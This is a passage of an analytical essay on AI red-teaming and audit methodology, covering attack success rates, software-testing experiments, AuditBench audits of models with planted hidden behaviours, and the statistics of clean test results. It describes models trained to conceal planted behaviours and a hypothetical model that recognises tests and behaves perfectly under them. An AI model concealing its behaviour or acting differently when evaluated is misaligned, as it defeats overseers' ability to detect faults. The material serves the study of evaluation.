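The most obvious source of variation is the tester. Replacing a human with an AI agent removes the effects of mood and fatigue, but results still vary because a different auditor model, or the same model with different tools, will probe different behaviors. Giving several auditors the same seeds at least lets a reviewer see how much their results differ.

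Time and access are just as important, and the company being examined often controls both. METR planned two days at OpenAI, but the company invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the earlier one. OpenAI also limited the dates they could examine and could redact non-public material, though METR says it left out nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI seems to have been generous. A less forthcoming company could have stopped after the first visit, and readers would have had a less detailed report about the same events.

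It is also hard to judge coverage, or how much of what the system might do the testers have examined. A reviewer can read a list of 500 fixed prompts and see what is missing, but open-ended probing has no such list. Good session records show what the testers tried, but nobody can list all the possible conversations for comparison. Reviewers can also miss things in the records themselves. The logs of a long agent task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues admit that no pass through them is sure to catch everything worth noticing. They published their own logs so that others could look again.

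Not knowing what an audit covers also makes the scores from auditing agents hard to interpret. If a seed library contains many situations that tempt a model to lie, every model will get a higher deception score than it would with a library mostly about something else. A deception score of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that a model deceives a fifth of its users. Anthropic says that the mix of situations in Petri is "largely arbitrary" and that the scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with one another.

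Comparisons are more reasonable when the seeds, auditors and judges stay the same. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on its in-house audit, and in a later report it described Mythos 5.1 as a slight step back on overall misaligned behaviour. Audits used this way combine a fixed set of starting points with free exploration from each one. They also share some weaknesses of fixed tests. For example, Petri's seeds are public, so future models may train on them.

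Open-ended probing also has no natural stopping point like the last item of a fixed test, so it ends when the testers run out of time, money or ideas. A team could agree to stop after several sessions in a row with nothing new, but it couldn't tell from those sessions alone whether few faults remained or the testers kept having the same ideas.

### Attack success rates

Red teams often try to make their results comparable by reporting an attack success rate, the share of attempts that elicit the unwanted behaviour. People use this percentage like a benchmark score, to rank models or to show that a repair has worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these comparisons often have no sound basis because the numbers measure different things.

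They compare the problem to a medical trial in which 65 per cent of patients survive on a new treatment and 40 per cent on the old one. These figures can't show that the new treatment is better if the first is for survival at two years and the second at three. A larger sample or a statistical test wouldn't help, because the figures measure different things.

One published study compared two ways of getting a language model to answer harmful requests. The newer method had a success rate of 0.89 and the older one 0.31, and the researchers concluded that the newer method was more effective. But the newer method had 392 tries at each request and in effect counted as successful if any of them worked, while the older method was scored on a single reply.

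The effect of counting any success, already large with five tries, is enormous with 392. If each try has an independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is just 1 per cent and the method gets 392 tries, this comes to 98 per cent. So a method that almost never works on a given try can score far higher than one that works nearly a third of the time. The newer method may still be better, but these figures can't show that. A fairer comparison would have allowed the older method 392 tries too. The model in this example, Meta's Llama 2, is very old, but the arithmetic is the same for any model.

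The name "attack success rate" adds to the confusion because the rate usually counts goals (the harmful requests on the list), not individual attacks. Researchers decide for each study how many attempts to allow per goal and how to combine the results. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often leave these choices unclear, and that the published code often omits the calculation. Without detailed logs, nobody can correct the figures later.

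Even when two exercises count in the same way, they may disagree about what counts as a success. A judge, often another language model, has to decide whether each reply was harmful, and it may make different mistakes on different systems. Let α be the true rate of harmful replies, h the share of them that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. The rate it reports will be, on average,

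hα + f(1 − α).

Suppose two systems both give harmful replies half the time. On the first, the judge catches 90 per cent of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the acceptable ones, so it reports a harmful-reply rate of 60 per cent. On the second, the judge catches 76 per cent and wrongly flags 16 per cent, so it reports 46 per cent. The judge is right about 80 per cent of replies in both cases, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors differ between the two systems.

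The list of requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study, which had reported success rates above 0.80 on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in that category, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The high success rates therefore mostly reflected answers that the models were arguably allowed to give.

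To make success rates comparable, Chouldechova and colleagues want red teams to define in advance what counts as success, what population the list of requests is meant to represent, and what attackers know and what resources they have. They also want red teams to report the judge's error rates separately for each system. These sensible requirements would turn that part of the exercise into a fixed-protocol test. But even a well-measured high rate can provide no evidence of danger if an acceptable system would have scored just as high.

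### Findings that need no comparison

A single finding still has value, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. Like Apollo Research, they note that red teams often look for an "existence proof" and may not intend to measure anything. The shop can fix the refund flaw without knowing how often customers would have found it or whether a competitor's agent has the same one.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that their evaluations can't cleanly rank models. They accept this because the standardisation that makes benchmarks comparable also helps keep them from measuring real work. An early demonstration that an agent can publish an app almost by itself is still useful to Apple, even if nobody knows how often the agent would succeed. The researchers told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, so that the company could prepare for a flood of such apps.

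This reply is convincing for single findings, but it covers less of what people later do with them, such as counting them. If one red team reports twelve problems in a model and another reports four in a rival model, the difference may come entirely from the teams, and neither count comes with a stated number of attempts.

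## What experiments show about scripted and exploratory testing

Red teams' findings are hard to compare, but software researchers have compared scripted and exploratory testing under controlled conditions. In three experiments, people tested the same text editor with and without scripts, and the researchers counted the defects they found with each method. The results conflict, mostly because the researchers counted time differently.

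### Where exploratory testing came from

The experiments tested claims that some practitioners had been making for about twenty years. The term "exploratory testing" comes from Cem Kaner, who began writing the textbook *Testing Computer Software* in 1983. Kaner recalled in *How Many Lightbulbs to Change a Tester?* (2004) that the book was meant to "foster rebellion" against some accepted beliefs about testing. Its 1988 edition contains the first known use of the term, according to *History of Definitions of ET* (2015) by the testing consultant James Bach.

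One belief about testing was that a professional writes detailed test cases first and then carries them out. In *Exploratory Testing 3.0*, James Bach and Michael Bolton blame the testing books that began to appear in 1972 and focused on documents and other things that people can count and store. Unscripted testing came to look unprofessional. After entering the field in 1987, Bach watched testers work and noticed that unscripted testing was good at finding bugs and heavily scripted testing wasn't.

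In 2001, Kaner and Bach disagreed about how to define exploratory testing. Kaner wanted the definition to say that no one may require testers to produce material that would let another tester reuse their tests or a manager review their work in detail. Exploratory testing defined this way rules out most of what an assurance reviewer would ask for. Bach's looser definition allows for records and for degrees of exploration. He had already helped devise session-based test management, a way of making exploratory work accountable to managers.

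### Students with and without test cases

Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius published the first controlled comparison of the two approaches in 2007. At the Helsinki University of Technology, 79 master's students looked for defects in jEdit, an open-source text editor. Some defects were already in the program, and the researchers planted others. Each student had two 90-minute sessions, one using test cases and one exploring a different set of features without them. The students wrote their own test cases beforehand, which took seven hours on average.

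Itkonen reports in *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing* (2011) that students found slightly more defects on average with exploratory testing (7.04) than with scripted testing (6.37). The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.27. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by how much the results vary, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about one time in eleven, so the researchers could not conclude that exploratory testing was better.

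The extra defects were also mostly unimportant. Added together, the students' reports listed 352 defects of normal severity or below from exploring and 291 from the scripts. The scripts were slightly ahead on severe and critical defects, 212 to 204. Exploring led only on defects that were already in the editor, not on the planted ones.

The clearest difference was in false reports, which are incomprehensible, repeat an earlier report or describe a defect that doesn't exist. Students filed about twice as many with scripts as without them, 2.08 each compared with 1.03. This is probably because testers following a script report every mismatch with the expected result without considering whether two mismatches have the same cause.

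Many students complained that they had run out of time, which may have hurt the results of scripted testing more than those of exploratory testing. Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, therefore repeated the experiment without a time limit, with 51 students from a later year of the same course. The students worked unsupervised over a few weeks, tested a smaller set of features, and reported their own hours.

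This time scripted testing found slightly more defects, 6.06 per student against 5.47 for exploratory testing. The effect size was again 0.27, but in the opposite direction, and the difference was again not statistically significant. Itkonen and Mäntylä conclude that the methods don't differ in how many defects they find. That is a bit strong, because by their own calculation an experiment of this size would miss a real difference as large as the one they saw about three times in five. Their significance test implies a plausible range from practically no difference to about 1.3 more defects per student for scripted testing. Still, two experiments have now found differences in opposite directions, so a large and consistent advantage for either method looks unlikely under these conditions.

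Exploratory testing took 4.6 hours on average, while scripted testing took 19.5, including 14.1 spent writing the test cases. Students found 1.49 defects an hour when exploring and 0.33 when using scripts. False reports were again more common with scripts, at 2.90 per student compared with 1.84.

Students who spent longer running their scripts tended to find more defects (a correlation of 0.45), but students who spent longer exploring did not (0.03). These correlations compare different people, so they can't show what any one explorer would have found with more time. Still, they give some reason to doubt that doubling a tester's time would make a probing exercise twice as good.

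### Counting the time spent writing scripts

In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (2014), Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues had 46 students and 24 practitioners from three companies each use either scripted or exploratory testing. Both groups had 90 minutes in total. The scripted group had to write and run its test cases in that time, while the exploratory group could start testing immediately. The program was again jEdit, with the same planted defects as one of the 2007 feature sets.

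The explorers won easily, with 8.34 defects each against 1.83. The effect size was 2.07, far above the usual threshold for a large effect.

| | First experiment (2007) | Replication (2013) | Equal total time (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79 students, each using both methods | 51 students, each using both methods | 46 students and 24 practitioners, each using one method |
| Time for exploring | 1.5 hours | 4.6 hours on average, no limit | 1.5 hours |
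| Time for scripted testing | 1.5 hours, after about 7 hours of writing | 5.4 hours, after about 14 hours of writing | 1.5 hours, including writing |
| Defects per person, exploring | 7.04 | 5.47 | 8.34 |
| Defects per person, scripted | 6.37 | 6.06 | 1.83 |
| Effect size | 0.27 for exploring, not significant | 0.27 for scripts, not significant | 2.07 for exploring, significant |
| False reports per person, exploring and scripted | 1.03 and 2.08 | 1.84 and 2.90 | 0.77 and 1.26, not significant |

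The row for scripted time explains most of the disagreement. Students in the earlier experiments needed seven or fourteen hours to write their test cases. Nobody could write and run a comparable set in a 90-minute session. Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that the scripted group probably had less time for running tests, and say that longer sessions would have been better but that companies are reluctant to give up so much staff time.

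Their experiment shows that a tester with an hour and a half, an unfamiliar program and no existing scripts should explore. It is much weaker evidence on whether a finished set of scripts finds more defects than a skilled explorer does, which is closer to what the 2007 experiment measured.

Time pressure may also explain why the explorers found more serious defects here when they hadn't in 2007. About 45 per cent of their defects were severe or critical, compared with 26 per cent for the scripted group. Thirty of the explorers' defects appeared only under a combination of three or more conditions, and the scripted group found just two of those. People writing test cases under time pressure probably start with the obvious ones and never reach the rest.

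This experiment's counts of false reports deserve little weight because they are inconsistent. The total given for exploratory testing is 27, but the separate figures for students and practitioners add up to 44, the same as the total for scripted testing. The evidence that scripts produce more false reports therefore depends on the two Finnish experiments, which shared a course and a teacher.

### Bolton's criticism of the 2007 experiment

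In DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, Bolton criticised the first experiment at length. Bolton has promoted exploratory testing for years but refused to claim the result as a win for it, because the study had too many problems.

The omission Bolton considers most serious is the time spent preparing the scripts. The 2007 paper's measure of "efficiency" covered only the 90-minute sessions, and the paper didn't mention the seven hours of script-writing until the eighth of its ten pages. The complaint is fair, and it strengthens the case for exploratory testing, which found as many defects in less than a fifth of the total time. The replication corrected the omission by reporting the hours for both methods.

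Bolton also objects that the testers were novices. Of the 79 students, 63 had never tested software. Bolton argues that if beginners juggle balls and then knives, they will drop about as many of each, and nobody will learn much about juggling. The 2014 experiment gives his objection some support. The 12 practitioners who explored found a median of nine defects, compared with six for the students. But practitioners also did better than students with scripts, and with so few people neither difference was significant. The experiments also used a text editor, a kind of program everyone taking part already knew how to use. An expert's advantage would probably be much greater on a hospital system or a trading platform.

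Bolton also objects that the paper describes training in test-case design but none in exploring. That was a reasonable reading of the paper, but Itkonen and Mäntylä later explained that students in both years had received the same training, including a 90-minute lecture on exploratory testing. One lecture is still not much preparation for a skill that Bolton and Bach teach professionally.

Bolton is right that the 2007 design gave explorers no chance to come back, since the students had only one session on each set of features. In practice, an exploratory tester may tour a feature quickly, return later for a closer look, and return again after the developers fix something, using each visit to guide the next. A reader replied under Bolton's essay that advocates of exploratory testing had offered no data of their own, which is also a fair point. Bach and Bolton argue mainly from what they have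 seen at work, and they have a commercial interest because they sell training in exploratory testing.

### What the defect counts leave out

All three experiments ended after one round of testing, but the benefits of scripts are supposed to come in later rounds. The replication's figures allow a rough estimate of when scripts would start to save time. Writing the test cases took 14.1 hours, and one round of exploring took 4.6. If a computer could then run the scripts without taking any of the testers' time, scripting would take less total time than exploring by the fourth round. If people had to run the scripts by hand, scripting might never save time, because running them took slightly longer than exploring in this experiment. Time is only part of the comparison, since rerunning scripts and exploring again serve different purposes.

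None of the researchers asked whether an outsider could check the work afterwards. Itkonen and Mäntylä list accountability, contracts and certification among the reasons an organisation might want test cases even if they find no extra defects, but leave all of them to future studies. In the 2014 experiment, exploratory testers handed in an average of 40 lines of text and screenshots and scripted testers 50, so exploratory testing did leave some record. But nobody tested whether an outsider could reconstruct a session from that record, which is the experiment an assurance reviewer would most like to see. Students in the Finnish experiments found logging the hardest part of exploratory testing, because it interrupted their work and they couldn't decide how much detail to record.

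The experiments also didn't measure long-run reliability. A developer wants to know whether the product will fail less often in its first year of use, and the number of defects found in a session is only a loose guide to that. Nobody followed jEdit's users to see which of the defects affected them.

The experiments give mixed evidence for the common argument that an organisation should use both methods because each finds what the other misses. In the replication, 51 students testing a text editor found 46 different defects, 40 of them by exploring and 44 with scripts, so at least 38 turned up both ways. With enough testers, either method found nearly all the defects that anyone found in that program. In an older student experiment on a different kind of software, which Afzal and colleagues cite, only 44 per cent of the defects turned up under more than one technique.

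Adding testers may matter more than mixing methods. Juristo and colleagues reviewed 25 years of experiments and concluded that combining testers finds more defects than combining techniques. In the replication, most students found about a dozen defects over both halves of the work, and none came close to 46.

### Audits of models with a planted flaw

The closest AI counterpart to these experiments is *AuditBench*, in which an auditor tries to identify a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model. It shows which kinds of access help an auditor by comparing tools for open-ended probing. Because no group works from a fixed script, it gives only indirect evidence of how probing compares with standardised testing.

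The researchers built each model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted the behaviour by training the model either on 3,000 example conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers gave the models either milder or stronger training to conceal it. Combining the 14 behaviours with two planting methods and two levels of concealment training produced 56 models.

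The auditor was an agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until the agent itself had written 25,000 tokens, and then had to name ten behaviours the model might be hiding. Another language model judged whether any of the ten was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools, or nearly 900 audits per set.

The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with only a chat window. Extra tools gave it more control over the text the model received. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of a reply, which may reveal things it has learned to hide in its replies. With text completion, the model continues raw text without the chat format.

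| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of audits that the Petri tool had already run | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
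| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Four other tools that read or adjust internal activity | Below 51.6% each |

The most successful approach worked because the helper's prompts were varied, which doesn't quite fit the idea that testers find things by choosing each step based on the last result. Each batch of prompts was fixed before the first reply arrived, as in a small scripted test. But the investigator could read the whole batch and give the helper a hint for the next one, so the approach combined broad batches of prompts with some adjustment between them.

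Access to the model's internals gave the investigator only limited help. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the milder concealment training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and with the stronger concealment training, tools that had helped on easier models often made the investigator worse. *AuditBench* gives three reasons a good tool may not help. The investigator may hardly use it, may be unable to tell useful output from noise, or may see the right evidence and not work out what it means. Human auditors presumably have the same problems, but an agent more capable than Haiku 4.5, which is now well behind the leading models, might have fewer.

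How the researchers had planted the flaw affected the results as much as the tools did. Text completion with a helper found 86.6 per cent of the behaviours that models had learned from documents when the concealment training was milder, and 82.6 per cent when it was stronger. Most of its advantage disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Nobody knows which of these models best resembles one that developed an unwanted behaviour by accident, so an auditor of a real model cannot know which success rate to expect.

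The Petri result comes closest to a comparison between fixed and free testing. Petri had run 106 fixed starting situations on each model in advance, and the investigator could read about the 50 most striking conversations. Overall, this slightly reduced the investigator's success rate, but the effect varied by behaviour. Successes rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs for deferring to users, and fell from 60 to 37 for a behaviour concerning animal welfare. The starting situations mostly offered opportunities for dramatic sabotage, and nobody had written them with these 14 behaviours in mind. The prepared situations helped the investigator find some things that free questioning missed, but distracted the investigator from others. This supports using both methods more strongly than the jEdit replication does.

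### What carries over to AI

Bolton's complaint about preparation time applies almost directly to *AuditBench*. The limit of 25,000 tokens covers only what the investigator writes, not the helper model's prompts, the target's answers to them, or the work that Petri had done beforehand. An investigator with a helper therefore got far more testing done within the same nominal budget. The helper may well be worth the extra computation, but the success rates alone can't show that, just as the 2007 defect counts couldn't show how long the scripts had taken to prepare.

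In the 2007 experiment, exploratory testing had no advantage on defects that the researchers had planted and a small one on defects that the programmers had left by accident. The dissertation doesn't report whether this difference was statistically significant, and it may be due to chance. But if planted flaws tend to be ones that a test designer would think of, an experiment that relies on them will underrate methods meant to find what nobody thought of. This possibility should worry AI researchers because the target in *AuditBench* is always a planted behaviour, whereas half the known defects in the jEdit replication were natural.

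The advice to combine testers probably also applies to AI auditing. If different people find different defects in a text editor, different auditing agents may find different faults in a model, at least if the agents don't all share the same underlying model and its tendencies.

The advantage in hours carries over less easily to AI. In the software experiments, people carried out both kinds of test by hand. A computer runs an AI benchmark, and the evaluator can repeat it on every new version for little more than the price of the computing. Reuse, which the software experiments left out, is therefore a much larger part of the case for fixed tests of AI. Exploratory testing has become cheaper too. Bolton argued in 2009 that a machine can check an output against an expected answer but cannot test, because testing needs human judgement. That claim is hard to defend now that an investigator agent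 can choose its next question after reading the last answer, even if its judgement is still fairly poor.

The students also had a user's guide that described how jEdit was supposed to behave, so they could usually recognise a defect. No such guide exists for most of what a language model might do, so an auditor may see the unwanted behaviour several times and mistake it for politeness. The editor was also not designed to hide its defects, whereas concealment by the model was one of the main factors in whether an *AuditBench* investigator succeeded.

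The features in the replication contained 48 known defects, and Itkonen and Mäntylä warn against applying their results to software with very few. An AI auditor may be looking for one serious fault in a model that otherwise behaves well. The average number of defects a method finds among dozens is a poor guide to its chance of finding that one fault.

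## What a clean result and a found failure each prove

An auditor who searches a model for one serious fault will either find it or report finding nothing. How much either result proves depends on how often a risky system and an acceptable one would each produce it, which evaluators can often estimate before they start. In general, then, finding the fault doesn't prove that the system is dangerous, nor does a clean result prove that it is safe.

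### No failures in n trials

Suppose the online shop's evaluator runs 500 new conversations, drawn at random from the kinds customers have, and the agent never pays a wrongful refund. If the agent's true rate of wrongful refunds is p, each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, and all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, evaluators rule out any rate that would have made a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

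(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives approximately p = 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this "rule of three" in 1983. The rule gives the shop an upper limit of 0.6 per cent, so with 1,000 conversations a day, the agent could still be paying out six wrongful refunds daily.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that gives no harmful reply to any of them could still give one to as many as 1 in 174 prompts of the same kind. Laboratories already have what they need to publish this limit, which is more informative than reporting only that testers observed no harmful replies.

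### Weighing a clean benchmark

The rule of three limits the failure rate, but a reviewer also wants to know how far a clean result should change their mind. That requires two hypotheses. Let pᵤ be the failure rate of a system too risky to release and pₛ the failure rate of an acceptable one. A clean result in n independent trials has probability (1 − pᵤ)ⁿ if the system is risky and (1 − pₛ)ⁿ if it is acceptable. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the system is risky than if it is acceptable:

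Λ₀ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ.

The 0 stands for zero failures. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the system is acceptable. The reviewer multiplies the odds before the test that the system is unacceptable by this ratio to get the odds afterwards.

Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the risky rate, because safety reports most commonly claim a 50 per cent improvement. The table uses this ratio for a test of 520 prompts and a reviewer who initially thinks the system is equally likely to be risky or acceptable.

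| | Risky rate of 1 in 100 | Risky rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable rate | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance of a clean result if risky | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| Chance of a clean result if acceptable | 7.4% | 77.1% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 0.073 | 0.77 |
| Reviewer's belief that the system is risky, after a clean result | 7% | 44% |
| Likelihood ratio of exactly one failure | 0.15 | 1.54 |
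| Reviewer's belief that the system is risky, after one failure | 13% | 61% |

A clean result is about 14 times as likely from an acceptable system as from a risky one when the risky rate is 1 in 100, but only 1.3 times as likely when the rate is 1 in 1,000, so in the second case the reviewer learns little. Clean results therefore provide the least evidence about the rarest harms, which may include the catastrophic ones.

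A clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence, but an acceptable system that fails on average once in 200 prompts will seldom produce one. Such a system can be expected to fail about 2.6 times, and only about one in fourteen will have no failures.

### One failure can be reassuring

The last two rows of the table are surprising. When the risky rate is 1 in 100, a reviewer who sees one failure in 520 trials should become less worried about the system. A risky system would have failed about five times and an acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure fits the acceptable system better. The likelihood ratio of exactly one failure is

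Λ₁ = (pᵤ / pₛ) × [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ⁻¹.

At these rates it comes to 0.15, so the result is about seven times as likely from an acceptable system as from the risky one. The evidence points towards the risky system only once there are at least four failures.

Kaur claims that if a risky system's harm rate is 1 in 100, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed failure. Both results, even the failure, are evidence that the system is acceptable, and the 1.4 compares only their strength on a logarithmic scale. Kaur later explains that whether a failure counts for or against the system depends on the risky rate. With 520 prompts, one failure is no evidence either way when that rate is about 1 in 375, and it counts against the system only when the rate is lower.

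The calculation concerns how often a system fails. One reproduced failure comes close to settling a separate question, whether the system can fail in that way at all. If the chance of a false alarm is ε, a reproduced failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 1%. A clean result is almost no evidence that the system can't fail that way, because a system that can but rarely does would usually pass too. The shop's forged transcript therefore refutes the claim that the agent never pays out on a forged transcript, but not the claim that it rarely does.

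### How many prompts are enough, and when no number is

An evaluator can also start from the strength of evidence required and work back to the number of prompts. Let τ (tau) be the likelihood ratio that a clean result must reach, and r the acceptable rate divided by the risky one. Then

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / [pᵤ(1 − r)].

If a risky system fails on 1 prompt in 100 and a safe one fails half as often (r = 1/2), it takes 458 prompts without a failure to cut the odds that the tested system is risky to a tenth of their starting value. With the same r, it takes 4,602 prompts if the risky system fails on 1 in 1,000, and 46,049 if it fails on 1 in 10,000.

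A regulator can calculate τ from its own judgments. Suppose it thinks that releasing a risky system would be L times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and puts the odds of risk before the test at O₀. It should approve release when the test brings those odds down to 1/L, so τ = 1/(L × O₀). If a bad release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the odds start even, τ is 0.01. A clean result then needs 915 prompts at a risky rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

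Every testing budget has a limit. If nobody can run more than N independent prompts, a clean benchmark cannot reach the required strength when the risky rate is below

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

Evaluators with a budget of 100,000 prompts can't even halve the odds of risk when the risky rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed budget. When the risky rate is 1 in 100,000, the ceiling for 100,000 clean prompts is a factor of about 1.65. Evaluators can't raise the ceiling afterwards by relabelling the results or combining them differently.

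Defining "acceptable" more strictly doesn't help much. Even if an acceptable system must never fail, so that r is zero, the number of prompts needed falls only by half. Counting something more common than the harm is more promising. The shop could record every conversation in which the agent treats pasted text as a company record, whether or not it then pays a refund. Finding these near misses would take far fewer prompts, but the shop would need a good argument that an agent with few near misses also pays few wrongful refunds.

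Nobody has good estimates of the rates of particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so Kaur doesn't claim that any of them lies below the limit. If one does, Kaur argues, laboratories should stop enlarging the benchmark and find another kind of evidence.

### Weighing a search that adapts

The same reasoning covers adaptive probing, with one change. A tester who chooses each message after reading the last reply isn't making independent draws, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. Let q₁ be the chance that such a campaign finds a failure in a risky system and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. If n separate campaigns all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

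[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose a campaign finds a failure in 90 per cent of risky systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, so that result is nine times as likely from an acceptable system as from a risky one. Finding a failure reverses the ratio to 0.9/0.1. If risky systems fail on 1 in 1,000 prompts, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence as the campaign's clean result.

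A campaign that succeeds against 90 per cent of risky systems but also against 85 per cent of acceptable ones is nearly useless. A clean result is only 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable system as from a risky one (0.15/0.10). Five clean results in a row give a factor of 7.6, less than the better campaign achieves with one. A successful attack is only about 1.06 times as likely against a risky system as against an acceptable one (0.90/0.85), so it is hardly evidence of risk. Yet both campaigns have the same 90 per cent success rate against risky systems. Even if red teams fixed the measurement problems in their attack success rates, a high rate would mean little until they also reported how often the attack succeeds against acceptable systems.

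Kaur made these figures up to illustrate the formula, and real ones are hard to get. To estimate q₁, an evaluator needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault, such as one with a planted flaw. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers catch the fault. The estimate also requires more than a few runs. If nine out of ten control campaigns succeed, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 55 per cent, in which case a clean campaign shifts the odds by a factor of two instead of nine.

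Estimating q₀ is even harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. An evaluator who can't find one can assume a high value for q₀, which errs toward understating what a clean result proves.

Trials are easy to miscount. A tester who sends a hundred messages in one connected search has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with nothing carried over, using either a different tester or a fresh random seed. The shop paid for one day of probing, so it has one trial.

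### Where the assumptions fail

All these formulas assume that trials are independent, but many benchmark prompts are near-copies written from a few templates. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. By this rough adjustment, the clean result is about twice as likely from an acceptable system as from an unacceptable one, instead of 14 times as likely.

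Published results don't always show what the evaluators counted. For Claude 2, now a very old model, Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Its testers sampled five replies to each prompt, but the company didn't publish how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often replies were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

The failure rates are also assumptions. The same 520 clean prompts move the odds by a factor of 14 or 1.3, depending on which risky rate the reviewer assumes. Reviewers would do better to calculate the ratio for several risky rates than to rely on one.

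A clean result also provides no evidence about use that differs from the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another at least three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. These benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers, not ordinary users, so the difference isn't necessarily a fault. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check the imitation.

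Strategic behaviour by the model weakens a clean result most. Suppose a risky model has a one in five chance of recognising a benchmark as a test, and behaves perfectly throughout if it does. It will produce a clean result at least a fifth of the time, however many prompts the evaluator adds, so a clean result can never be more than five times as likely from an acceptable system as from this one. Kaur argues more generally that if all of a model's answers follow from one decision about how to behave under test, the evaluator can learn no more from the answers than that decision reveals. Positive controls become less reliable too, because a control model that doesn't hide its fault makes the testers look better than they would be against one that does.

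### Finding faults and estimating reliability are different jobs

Finding and repairing many faults may not make a system much more reliable. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two ways of testing software. In debug testing, testers target the places where they expect trouble. In operational testing, they draw inputs at random, in the proportions that users will supply them, and wait for failures. Only operational testing gives a direct estimate of how often the program will fail in use.

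Suppose users hit fault i with probability uᵢ each time they use the program, one test finds it with probability dᵢ, and developers successfully repair everything the testers find. After T tests, the failure rate that remains is on average the sum, over all the faults, of

uᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ.

A fault that users rarely hit adds almost nothing to this sum, so repairing it barely reduces the total. If debug testing is good at finding only such faults, it can continue "with apparent success" while achieving almost nothing. Frankl and colleagues call this the debugger's nightmare.

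Their numerical example is a program with six faults. Users hit the large one 1 per cent of the time and each of the five small ones 0.1 per cent of the time, so the program fails 1.5 per cent of the time. The developer wants to cut that to 1 per cent or less, which requires repairing either the large fault or all five small ones. There is time for six tests. The debug tester aims one test at the part of the program around each fault, and has a 1 per cent chance of finding the large one.

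| Method | Finds at least one fault | Reaches the target | Average failure rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 5.8% | 1.44% |
| Debug testing, certain to find every small fault | 100% | 100% | 0.99% |
| Debug testing, 70% chance of finding each small fault | 99.8% | 17.6% | 1.14% |
| Debug testing, 50% chance of finding each small fault | 96.9% | 4.1% | 1.24% |
| Debug testing, certain to find four small faults, 1% chance of finding the fifth | 100% | 2.0% | 1.09% |

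(Frankl and colleagues print 0.10 per cent for the average in the second row. This seems to be a slip, since the large fault alone causes a failure rate of 1 per cent and the tester almost always misses it.)

The tester in the last row always finds at least four of the six faults but reaches the target only one time in fifty. Operational testing usually finds nothing but reaches the target more often, because it has six chances to hit the large fault. Even the perfect fault-finder in the second row, who removes five of the six faults, lowers the failure rate by only about a third.

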